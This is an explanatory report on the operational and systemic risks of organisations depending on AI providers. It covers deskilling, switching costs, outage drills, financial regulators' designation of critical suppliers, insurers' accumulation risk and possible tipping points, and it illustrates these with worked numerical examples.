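Losing access to AI suddenly may do additional harm. In an experiment with 71 American undergraduates, those who expected to use ChatGPT but found it unavailable wrote less and took longer than those who had never expected to use it. They were also more willing to accept wrong answers from an AI system afterwards. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that office staff could perform worse in their first hour without AI than their underlying skills would predict.

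### From months to years

None of these studies followed people through a decade of ordinary use, and their results can't be extrapolated to one. The decline in detection in Poland must level off, because at 6 points every three months detection would reach zero within a year. Three months of data can't show where it will level off. The programming experiments lasted about an hour and used chatbots. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm to learning, because people using them have less to think about.

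Short trials like the Norwegian one also follow the same people throughout, so they cannot detect skills lost through staff turnover. Suppose a department replaces 15% of its staff each year and every newcomer learns the job with AI. After five years, only 44% of the staff would have done the job without it ($0.85^5$), and after ten years 20%. The department would lose most of its ability to work without AI even if no individual forgot anything.

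Human expertise can be lost when employers stop hiring beginners. Using American payroll records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and no such fall among experienced workers in those occupations. The comparison allows for shocks that hit whole firms, but it can't prove that AI was the cause. If junior posts stay empty, there will be fewer experienced people to call on in the 2030s, and employers wouldn't be able to see that shortage coming from their present staff.

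A lost skill matters as a fallback if the function it served can't wait for the AI to return and no other tool will do. Most skills that people have lost don't meet both conditions, so losing them isn't a danger. Few offices, for example, need anyone who can take shorthand.

### Old software and fitted workflows

Unused software goes out of date even if nobody forgets how to use it. The council that sorts its letters with AI may have kept a copy of the program it used before. After two years, that program lacks every change made to the benefit rules in that time. If there have been 30 changes and each takes half a day to enter, the council needs 15 working days before it can use the program, assuming that the licence is still valid and somebody remembers how it works.

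A rival's AI model can be a poor substitute for a similar reason. Staff adjust their instructions until one model gives them what they want, and build later steps around details of its output, such as where it puts the date. An equally capable model may then fail more often because it puts the date somewhere else. Suppose a job has ten steps. If the usual model gets each step right 99.7% of the time, it completes 97% of jobs without correction. A new model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes only 74% ($0.97^{10}$).

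Fixing these small failures takes time. If an office has 120 sets of instructions and needs three hours to adjust and test each one, two employees working 36 hours a week will take five weeks. Economists call this work a switching cost. It doesn't appear in any comparison of the two models' prices, and it grows with every new use the office finds for its current model.

### Why the loss is hard to reverse

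Suppose a department's clerks cost £500,000 a year and an AI system that does the same work costs £200,000. The department dismisses the clerks. Hiring and training new ones would cost £600,000, or £200,000 a year spread over three years. If the department had kept the clerks, it would have gone back to them once the AI system cost more than £500,000 a year. Now it will keep the AI system at any price below £700,000. At £600,000, two departments with identical work would make opposite choices because one had dismissed its clerks years earlier, an effect economists call hysteresis.

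The calculation assumes there are clerks to hire. One council can recruit from its neighbours, but if 200 councils dismissed their clerks, most would have to train new ones. Suppose each experienced clerk can train two newcomers a year, and each newcomer can do the same the year after. A council with one clerk left would have three after one year, nine after two and 27 after three. If it had kept five, it would have 15 after one year and 45 after two. Keeping a few people who can teach the job may therefore be worth much more than the work they do.

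An outage may not lead people to rebuild working alternatives, because once the AI is back, using it is again the quicker way to do each piece of work. Practising without it takes time and effort now and helps only in a failure that may not come for years, so a manager who skips the practice will probably look efficient.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model, but how quickly it could take over depends on whether the organisation has already installed and tested it. An organisation that still has to buy computers during a general failure will be competing for them with others in the same position.

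A fallback model can run on modest hardware. To protect data, Oertel and colleagues ran their chatbot on their own equipment, using Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 32 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion parameters would take up about 1,000 gigabytes and need several specialised processors. With its slower reasoning mode off and given only the task description, Qwen3-32B failed one of the three programming tasks at the first attempt ten times out of ten. It could still be a good fallback for sorting letters, provided someone on the staff knows how to keep it running.

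A downloaded model may share flaws with the one it replaces, especially if both descend from the same original. A shared origin can be hard to discover. In a report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the Republican chairs of two US House committees warn that developers can adapt and rename a Chinese open-weight model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A company could then buy a main product and a backup from different vendors without knowing that both contain the same model.

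The chairs of the committees that examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, are mainly concerned that American companies will come to depend on Chinese open-weight AI models and be unable to remove them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The foreword to the committees' report, however, gives that time and cost for earlier technology from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the two companies' network equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The foreword says that replacing products derived from AI models "can take months of work".

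Both estimates could be right. If a company has 40 products that contain the model, and two teams that each need three months per product, replacing the model in all of them will take five years. The company would first have to find those products, which the chairs expect to be far harder than finding a radio on a tower. The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because software needs no new equipment on site and a company can hire more teams. The chairs also have a policy to promote, government support for American open-weight models.

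The report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. If that became law, a contractor could lose the right to use a backup that still worked. The foreword also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, existing copies would keep running, but their owners might not get newer models, and the fallback would gradually become less adequate for its intended work.

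### Detecting the loss

The most direct test is to switch the AI off and time how quickly people do the work without it. In the first section's example, nurses could sort test results at 70% of the normal rate without the model. If a drill showed that they now worked at only 50%, the total waiting time for urgent patients in an eight-hour outage would rise from 9.6 hours to 16. The hospital could run the drill safely by leaving the model on in another room, where a doctor watches for urgent results that the nurses have not yet reached.

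Asking staff whether they could cope without AI is much less reliable. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, 18 of 33 participants rated their understanding of both pieces of code the same, although on average they found fewer errors in the one they had written with the chatbot. Telling people not to use AI isn't enough either. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

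Speed is easier to measure than quality. A hospital would need about 1,250 patients before a fall in its detection rate from 30% to 25%, and another 1,250 after it, to have an 80% chance of noticing the change. A small clinic will never get that many patients from a drill. It could instead test its staff on old cases with known answers, or plant errors, as Oertel and colleagues did, and count how many the staff find.

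A drill should also measure switching time, from when the usual model stops until the replacement produces acceptable work. Automatic failover may redirect a request in a second, but switching time also includes any approval the staff need and all the corrections they make. The slowest of several drills is a better guide than the average, because a real failure may well happen under bad conditions.

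A count of staff who can do the task unaided should include only those who have done it recently, and it should be made for each shift. Suppose a register of qualified staff lists six nurses who can sort results without the model, and each works a quarter of all shifts, independently of the others. When the model fails, the chance that none of them is on duty is $0.75^6$, or about 18%.

Organisations would have to repeat these measurements because staff leave and workflows change. Harvard Business Review's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain* (2015) describes companies tracking their exposure daily or weekly. A half-day drill once a month would probably be enough for most offices. If staff work at 70% of their normal pace during the drill, the office loses about 0.7% of the month's output, and staff get practice as well as a test.

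A fallback that is always running needs no drill. In the British study in the fifth section, the estimated loss to finance from a satellite navigation outage was zero, because exchanges and trading firms have their own accurate clocks. Those clocks run all the time, so their owners can compare them with satellite time on any day and find out if one has begun to drift. An office can do much the same by always sending a twentieth of its letters to a second model and another twentieth to a clerk.

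## When dependence becomes a risk to the whole system

An office that practises working without AI learns how long it could survive an interruption and how long it would need to recover. A country could cope if one office stopped for a day, but perhaps not if its ambulance services, hospitals and banks all stopped in the same hour. To find out whether a single failure could stop them all, someone has to combine the measurements from many organisations.

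### Counting the functions that would stop together

Let $S_i$ be the time to survive of function $i$, and $R_{ij}$ its time to recover after provider $j$ fails, both in hours. The number of functions down $t$ hours after the failure is

$$N_j(t) = \text{number of functions } i \text{ for which } S_i < t < R_{ij}.$$

The higher this number climbs, and the longer it stays high, the more dangerous the provider.

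In a hypothetical country, provider A receives 60% of spending on AI and provider B receives 5%. The recovery times below assume that the failed provider stays down, so its customers have to find a substitute. A dash means that the function doesn't use that provider.

| Function | Hours it can survive | Hours to recover if A fails | Hours to recover if B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance dispatch | 1 | – | 12 |
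| Sorting hospital test results | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| Fraud checks on card payments | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Payroll | 48 | 60 | – |
| Answering benefit letters | 240 | 100 | – |

If A fails, only payroll stops, from hour 48 to hour 60. If B fails, ambulance dispatch stops after one hour, test-result sorting after four and fraud checks after eight, so all three are down between hours 8 and 12. B is the more dangerous provider, although A does twelve times as much business. This could happen if B specialises in transcribing emergency calls and reading medical and payment records, and its customers have no ready substitute, while most of A's customers do office work that a rival's model could take over.

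B could have a hundred outages of under an hour without stopping any of the five functions, so customers might not learn from its record that a longer outage would be dangerous. Most recorded incidents at AI providers are short, so customers mostly have experience with failures too brief to matter here.

The count should also cover whatever the providers share. Suppose the hospitals recover from A's failure in two hours by moving their work to B. If both providers run in one data centre and it fails, the hospitals can't move their work to B, and recovery might take 30 hours. Four of the five functions would then stop at some point.

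The test counts an ambulance service and a payroll office equally, and choosing weights to correct this would be a matter of judgement. It also treats recovery times as fixed, although a switch that takes two hours in a drill may take much longer when every hospital is switching at once.

### How finance scores importance

Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have ranked banks by the damage their failure would do. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores large banks on indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for the world's large banks. A bank whose average share reaches 1.3% counts as globally systemically important and must hold extra capital, which increases in steps with the score.

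Wraight (2026) reports in *PRA keeps HSBC, Barclays and Standard Chartered on G-SII list* that all three banks' scores fell this year while their extra capital requirements stayed the same. The requirements are set by band, so they change only when a score crosses from one band to the next.

The method is a poor model for AI for two reasons. It measures substitutability by volume, such as the value of the payments a bank processes, rather than by how long customers would need to replace the bank. The Committee also capped the score for this category, because the few banks that dominate payments and custody were scoring higher than it had intended. But for a hospital choosing an AI provider, the difficulty of replacement may matter more than all other factors combined.

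An average can also hide a supplier that the test above would identify. Suppose a score for the two invented providers gives equal weight to three measures: share of spending, share of links with other organisations, and share of functions that have no substitute and would stop if the provider failed. A has 60%, 50% and 25%, which averages 45%. B has 5%, 10% and 75%, which averages 30%. A ranks first, although its failure would stop one function and B's would stop three. B would overtake A only if the third measure counted for about half of the score, and measurement cannot determine the right weight.

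Composite scores still have advantages. Every bank reports the same figures, so a regulator can compare banks from year to year, and a bank with a high score will find it hard to argue for special treatment. A regulator could keep most of these advantages for AI by publishing the parts next to the total, so that anyone reading the three columns for B would notice the 75%.

### Critical technology suppliers in the EU and the UK

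The rules for technology suppliers rely on information, testing and inspection because extra capital, which helps a bank absorb losses, does not restart a data centre.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate a technology supplier as critical. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes a prescriptive method with four criteria: how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its financial clients are, how much they rely on it for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

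On 18 November 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical, using registers in which financial firms list their contracts for technology services, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The suppliers include cloud, data-centre and network companies and makers of specialised financial software. The registers are probably the closest existing equivalent to the AI register described in the third section.

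Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on the list of designated suppliers, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, but there is no timetable. A lead overseer can demand information from a designated supplier, inspect it and make recommendations, and the law allows fines in some circumstances.

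The United Kingdom has a similar system for Critical Third Parties. Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026) explains that the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created it, and that the Treasury decides whom to designate after consulting the suppliers, the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators. The legal test is whether a supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the supplier's services are to essential activities, and how many and what types of firms use them.

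The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 followed on 17 November. Form3, which processes payments, runs on several clouds. That protects its customers if one cloud fails, but not if there is a fault in Form3's own software.

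None of the nine designated companies is a specialist AI developer. Google makes the Gemini models, and Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models, but British regulators oversee only the specific services of these companies that they consider systemic. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) says that Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations but noted that the government may need to add specific AI firms.

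There is some evidence that this dependence already exists. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) gives the latest results from the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's survey of financial firms about AI.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside suppliers' share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Outside suppliers' share of the most important AI systems | 35% | 53% |
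| Share of AI systems that firms rate as most important | 16% | 7% |

Firms reported so many more AI systems in 2026 that the number of important ones rose, even though the bottom row could make the risk appear to be shrinking. Outside suppliers' share of these important systems also rose, from 35% to 53%, so the number they supplied must have grown by more than half. Part of that increase could reflect which firms answered.

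Designation would not protect customers from every way of losing a model. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European supervisors would have over American cloud companies, although the list includes some EU subsidiaries. A European overseer might make a provider rehearse recovering from a broken database, but it could not have overruled the American order that removed Fable 5 in June.

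### What regulators want to measure

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. In December 2025 its scientific committee published a report on features of AI that could amplify a crisis, including concentration among suppliers, the similarity of models and the difficulty of monitoring. Its proposals included labelling financial products that use AI. The labels are meant for customers, but supervisors could also count the labelled products.

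In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, proposed indicators for tracking reliance on outside AI suppliers. These cover how critical each service is, how concentrated the supply is and how easily firms could replace it. The Board also found that most authorities had barely begun tracking this reliance. They lacked data and had no common definitions for comparing the data they did have.

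In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also identified concentration among suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026). The Bank relies on its regular survey, what supervisors hear from firms, and an AI Consortium of outside experts that has concentration as a main topic.

The survey shows that firms can tell the Bank little about the AI systems they buy. Only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of these systems, compared with 77% for the systems they build. 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. A firm that doesn't know how a system works will struggle to say which cloud it runs on or how long it would take to replace. Respondents expect the problem to grow. While 40% rate critical dependence on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern today, 63% do so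 for the next one to three years.

In November 2026, the European Central Bank recommended that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. But if each firm maps only its own dependence, nobody will see whether many firms have chosen the same fallback. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Christine Lagarde, who heads the central bank and chairs the Systemic Risk Board, has said AI is testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions.

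Insurers have the same gap in their data. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents rely on the same three model providers, the same two or three clouds, or the same tools and data sources, or how much traffic passes between agents.

DORA requires financial firms to report serious technology failures. The first annual summary of these reports attributed a third of failures to outside suppliers, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. This share doesn't measure $\beta$ in the sixth section's model of shared failures, because a supplier that serves a single bank can cause a failure that affects no other bank. To estimate $\beta$, an analyst would need to know which reports described the same event.

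### Setting a limit for wrong answers

British financial firms already produce something close to a time to survive. Each firm must list its important business services, such as paying out pensions, and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest or most extensive tolerable disruption. It must then show that it could stay within those limits in a severe but plausible scenario.

Shelby argues that firms often leave AI out of this exercise. One department checks whether a model is accurate, fair and well documented, another plans for outages, and the two rarely share a list. A firm can therefore rely on an excellent model for a vital service and have no plan for what to do if the model becomes unavailable.

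Shelby proposes that firms list the AI components behind every important service, including those inside purchased software, and sort them by how critical they are and how easily the firm could do without them. A component is substitutable if another model could take over with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form, and irreducible if the firm has no workable fallback. The worst combination is an irreducible component in a critical service.

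For example, a bank might replace its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. If the bank keeps the old rules up to date, it can go back to them. If it scraps them, the model becomes irreducible, even though its accuracy hasn't changed and a review of the model alone would find nothing wrong. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if it exists on paper but nobody has the staff or skill to carry it out.

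The more original part of the proposal concerns models that keep running but get worse. An impact tolerance measured in hours would not detect this failure, so Shelby wants firms to also set a limit for wrong answers and test the model on questions with known answers.

Suppose a council accepts that its model misreads 2% of benefit letters, and wants to know quickly whether an update raises that to 8%. Every day it tests the model on 100 randomly chosen past letters, and it switches to its fallback if the number of mistakes reaches a set limit.

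| Limit that triggers the fallback | Chance of a false alarm each day | Chance of catching the fault on the first day | Chance of catching it within two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mistakes | 5% | 91% | 99% |
| 7 mistakes | 0.4% | 70% | 91% |

With a limit of five, the council would stop using a working model about once every 20 days because of a false alarm, and its staff would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. With a limit of seven, false alarms would occur about once every 250 days, but a faulty model would have a 30% chance of going undetected through its first day. The right limit depends on how much harm a day of wrong letters does and how much the fallback costs.

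Shelby acknowledges that the categories are qualitative and that their thresholds still need calibrating. The ratio of recovery time to survival time could be used to calibrate them. A function stops if its ratio is above 1. In the invented country, the ratio after a failure of B is 12 for ambulance dispatch, 7.5 for hospital test results and 3 for fraud checks. The ratio also shows how much a firm has to improve.

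Checking for wrong answers is harder when a provider runs the model and can change it without notice, as Shelby concedes. The paper illustrates its method only with invented cases, so nobody knows whether firms would classify their own dependencies honestly. For example, a manager whose department has just dismissed its clerks has a reason to classify a component as degradable even if it isn't.

A firm alone also can't see how many others depend on the same supplier. Shelby recommends that each firm at least add up its own uses of a provider, since a chatbot, an office assistant and a document checker may each be minor but matter a lot if they all fail together. Adding up uses across firms is a job for regulators, or for insurers, who have money at stake.

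### How insurers add up the losses from one failure

An insurer can survive many unrelated claims far more easily than the same number arriving at once. Insurers call the danger of simultaneous claims accumulation risk. To estimate it, they describe an event, such as a three-day failure of one AI provider, and work out which policyholders' businesses it would interrupt. They then add up what they would owe on each policy, after its waiting period and up to its limit. Repeating this for many events, each with an estimated probability, gives the total loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years.

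Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance a year of a £1 million claim for lost AI services. On average, the insurer pays £10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will reach about £20 million once in 250 years. Now suppose 500 of the customers use the same provider, which has a 1% chance a year of a long failure that hits them all. The average is still £10 million, but about once a century the insurer owes at least £500 million. An insurer that looked only at average claims would charge the same premium in both cases, and in the second it could go bankrupt.

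Trout and colleagues see several sources of losses that affect many insurance policies at once, including cloud services, widely used applications, model providers and weaknesses common to all models. A court ruling that widened the liability of AI users would also have this effect. Unexpected interactions between large numbers of agents might too, and they consider this the least understood source.

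They also argue that the danger may be smaller than it looks, because most developers of AI applications keep a backup with a different provider that can take over at once, and each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways. In the example, if 400 of the 500 affected customers had backups and all of them worked, the insurer would owe £100 million instead of £500 million. If three in ten of those backups failed, it would owe £220 million.

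The evidence for this argument is mixed. On 3 September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 had recovered before most other Claude models failed, which supports the point about model families. But in the earlier records, Anthropic's chatbot and API usually failed on the same days. Many businesses pay two providers, but they may not be able to switch between them within minutes.

Trout and colleagues argue that because AI companies rebuild much of their technology every few months, a hidden flaw has less time to do harm than it would in a product that stays in use for decades. A flaw that causes £2 million of damage a month would cost £8 million if a rebuild removed it after four months, but £120 million if it lasted five years.

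This seems right for flaws that cause damage slowly. It doesn't help with a sudden outage, and rebuilding can cause one. The API errors at OpenAI in March 2026 and the Cloudflare failure in November 2025 both began with a change engineers made to a working system.

Insurers currently mostly exclude large outages at model providers from their policies, or limit cover to tens of millions of dollars, according to Trout and colleagues. A customer can therefore be insured against its own agent's mistakes but not against a provider outage that would affect everyone. Even a policy without the exclusion would usually have a waiting period of eight to 12 hours, by the end of which ambulance dispatch in the invented country would be working again, or nearly so.

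Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to build detailed scenarios like those they have built for cloud failures, and think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030. Trout and two co-authors work for a company that develops a safety standard for AI agents, so they have an interest in that market. Their best precedent is nuclear power, where insurers rated the risk of incidents remarkably accurately by the 1970s despite having very little data, probably because they sent engineers to inspect the plants. An insurer could likewise ask a customer that relies on AI to switch to its backup while an inspector watches.

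### Is there a tipping point?

If a country's reliance on AI becomes dangerous at a specific level, regulators could try to keep it below that level. If the danger rises smoothly, any limit they set is a compromise between safety and cost. Research on networks gives some support to both possibilities.

Some models suggest that there is a tipping point. In the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, two networks that depend on each other collapse abruptly once losses pass a threshold. But Korkali and colleagues found that more realistic models of power grids behaved very differently. Most AI dependencies also run in one direction, which makes the decline gradual.

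Individual functions have sharp limits. An ambulance service that can last one hour of an outage is in trouble after two. But a country has thousands of functions with different limits. If 1,000 functions could each survive for exactly eight hours, they would all stop in the ninth, which would be a national disaster. If their limits were spread evenly between zero and 48 hours, about 21 more would stop each hour, with no sudden jump. This variation does not make the country safe, because the first functions would stop almost at once, and in Watts's model a few very fragile members can bring down others that would have survived.

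When organizations compete for the same help, harm can begin at a definite point and then grow gradually. Suppose several hospitals lose the same model, each can keep running without it for 12 hours, and the only firm able to install a replacement can handle two hospitals an hour. The firm can reach 24 hospitals in time. If 24 hospitals depend on the model, none stops. If 25 do, one stops, and each additional hospital adds one more, so if 40 do, 16 stop.

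A true tipping point appears when taking over a failed provider's work causes other providers to fail. In the fourth section's example, the three remaining providers can handle 37% of the failed one's work, but at 38% all three could crash. If they turn away the excess instead, there is no tipping point. Whether one exists therefore depends partly on the system's design, and engineers can remove some tipping points without knowing exactly where they are.

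Regulators can't wait for data to settle the matter. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy generally, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. The dilemma is particularly hard for rare collapses, because a system close to collapse can have the same record of small, contained outages as one far from it.

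The law either designates a supplier or doesn't, so a 1% rise in a supplier's importance can change its legal status. Requirements that increase in bands, as they do for bank capital, would suit a gradual risk better. A provider whose failure would stop one critical function might have to report its outages in detail, while one whose failure would stop five at once might also have to hold spare capacity and practise moving its customers to a competitor.

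Supervisors could also track the margin between how long an organization can operate without its AI model and how long it takes to switch to another, even if they don't agree on what margin is dangerous. Suppose a hospital can last four hours without its model and took two hours to switch in last year's drill. If this year's drill takes three and a half hours, the margin has fallen from two hours to 30 minutes, although the hospital still passes the test and its provider's market share may not have changed.
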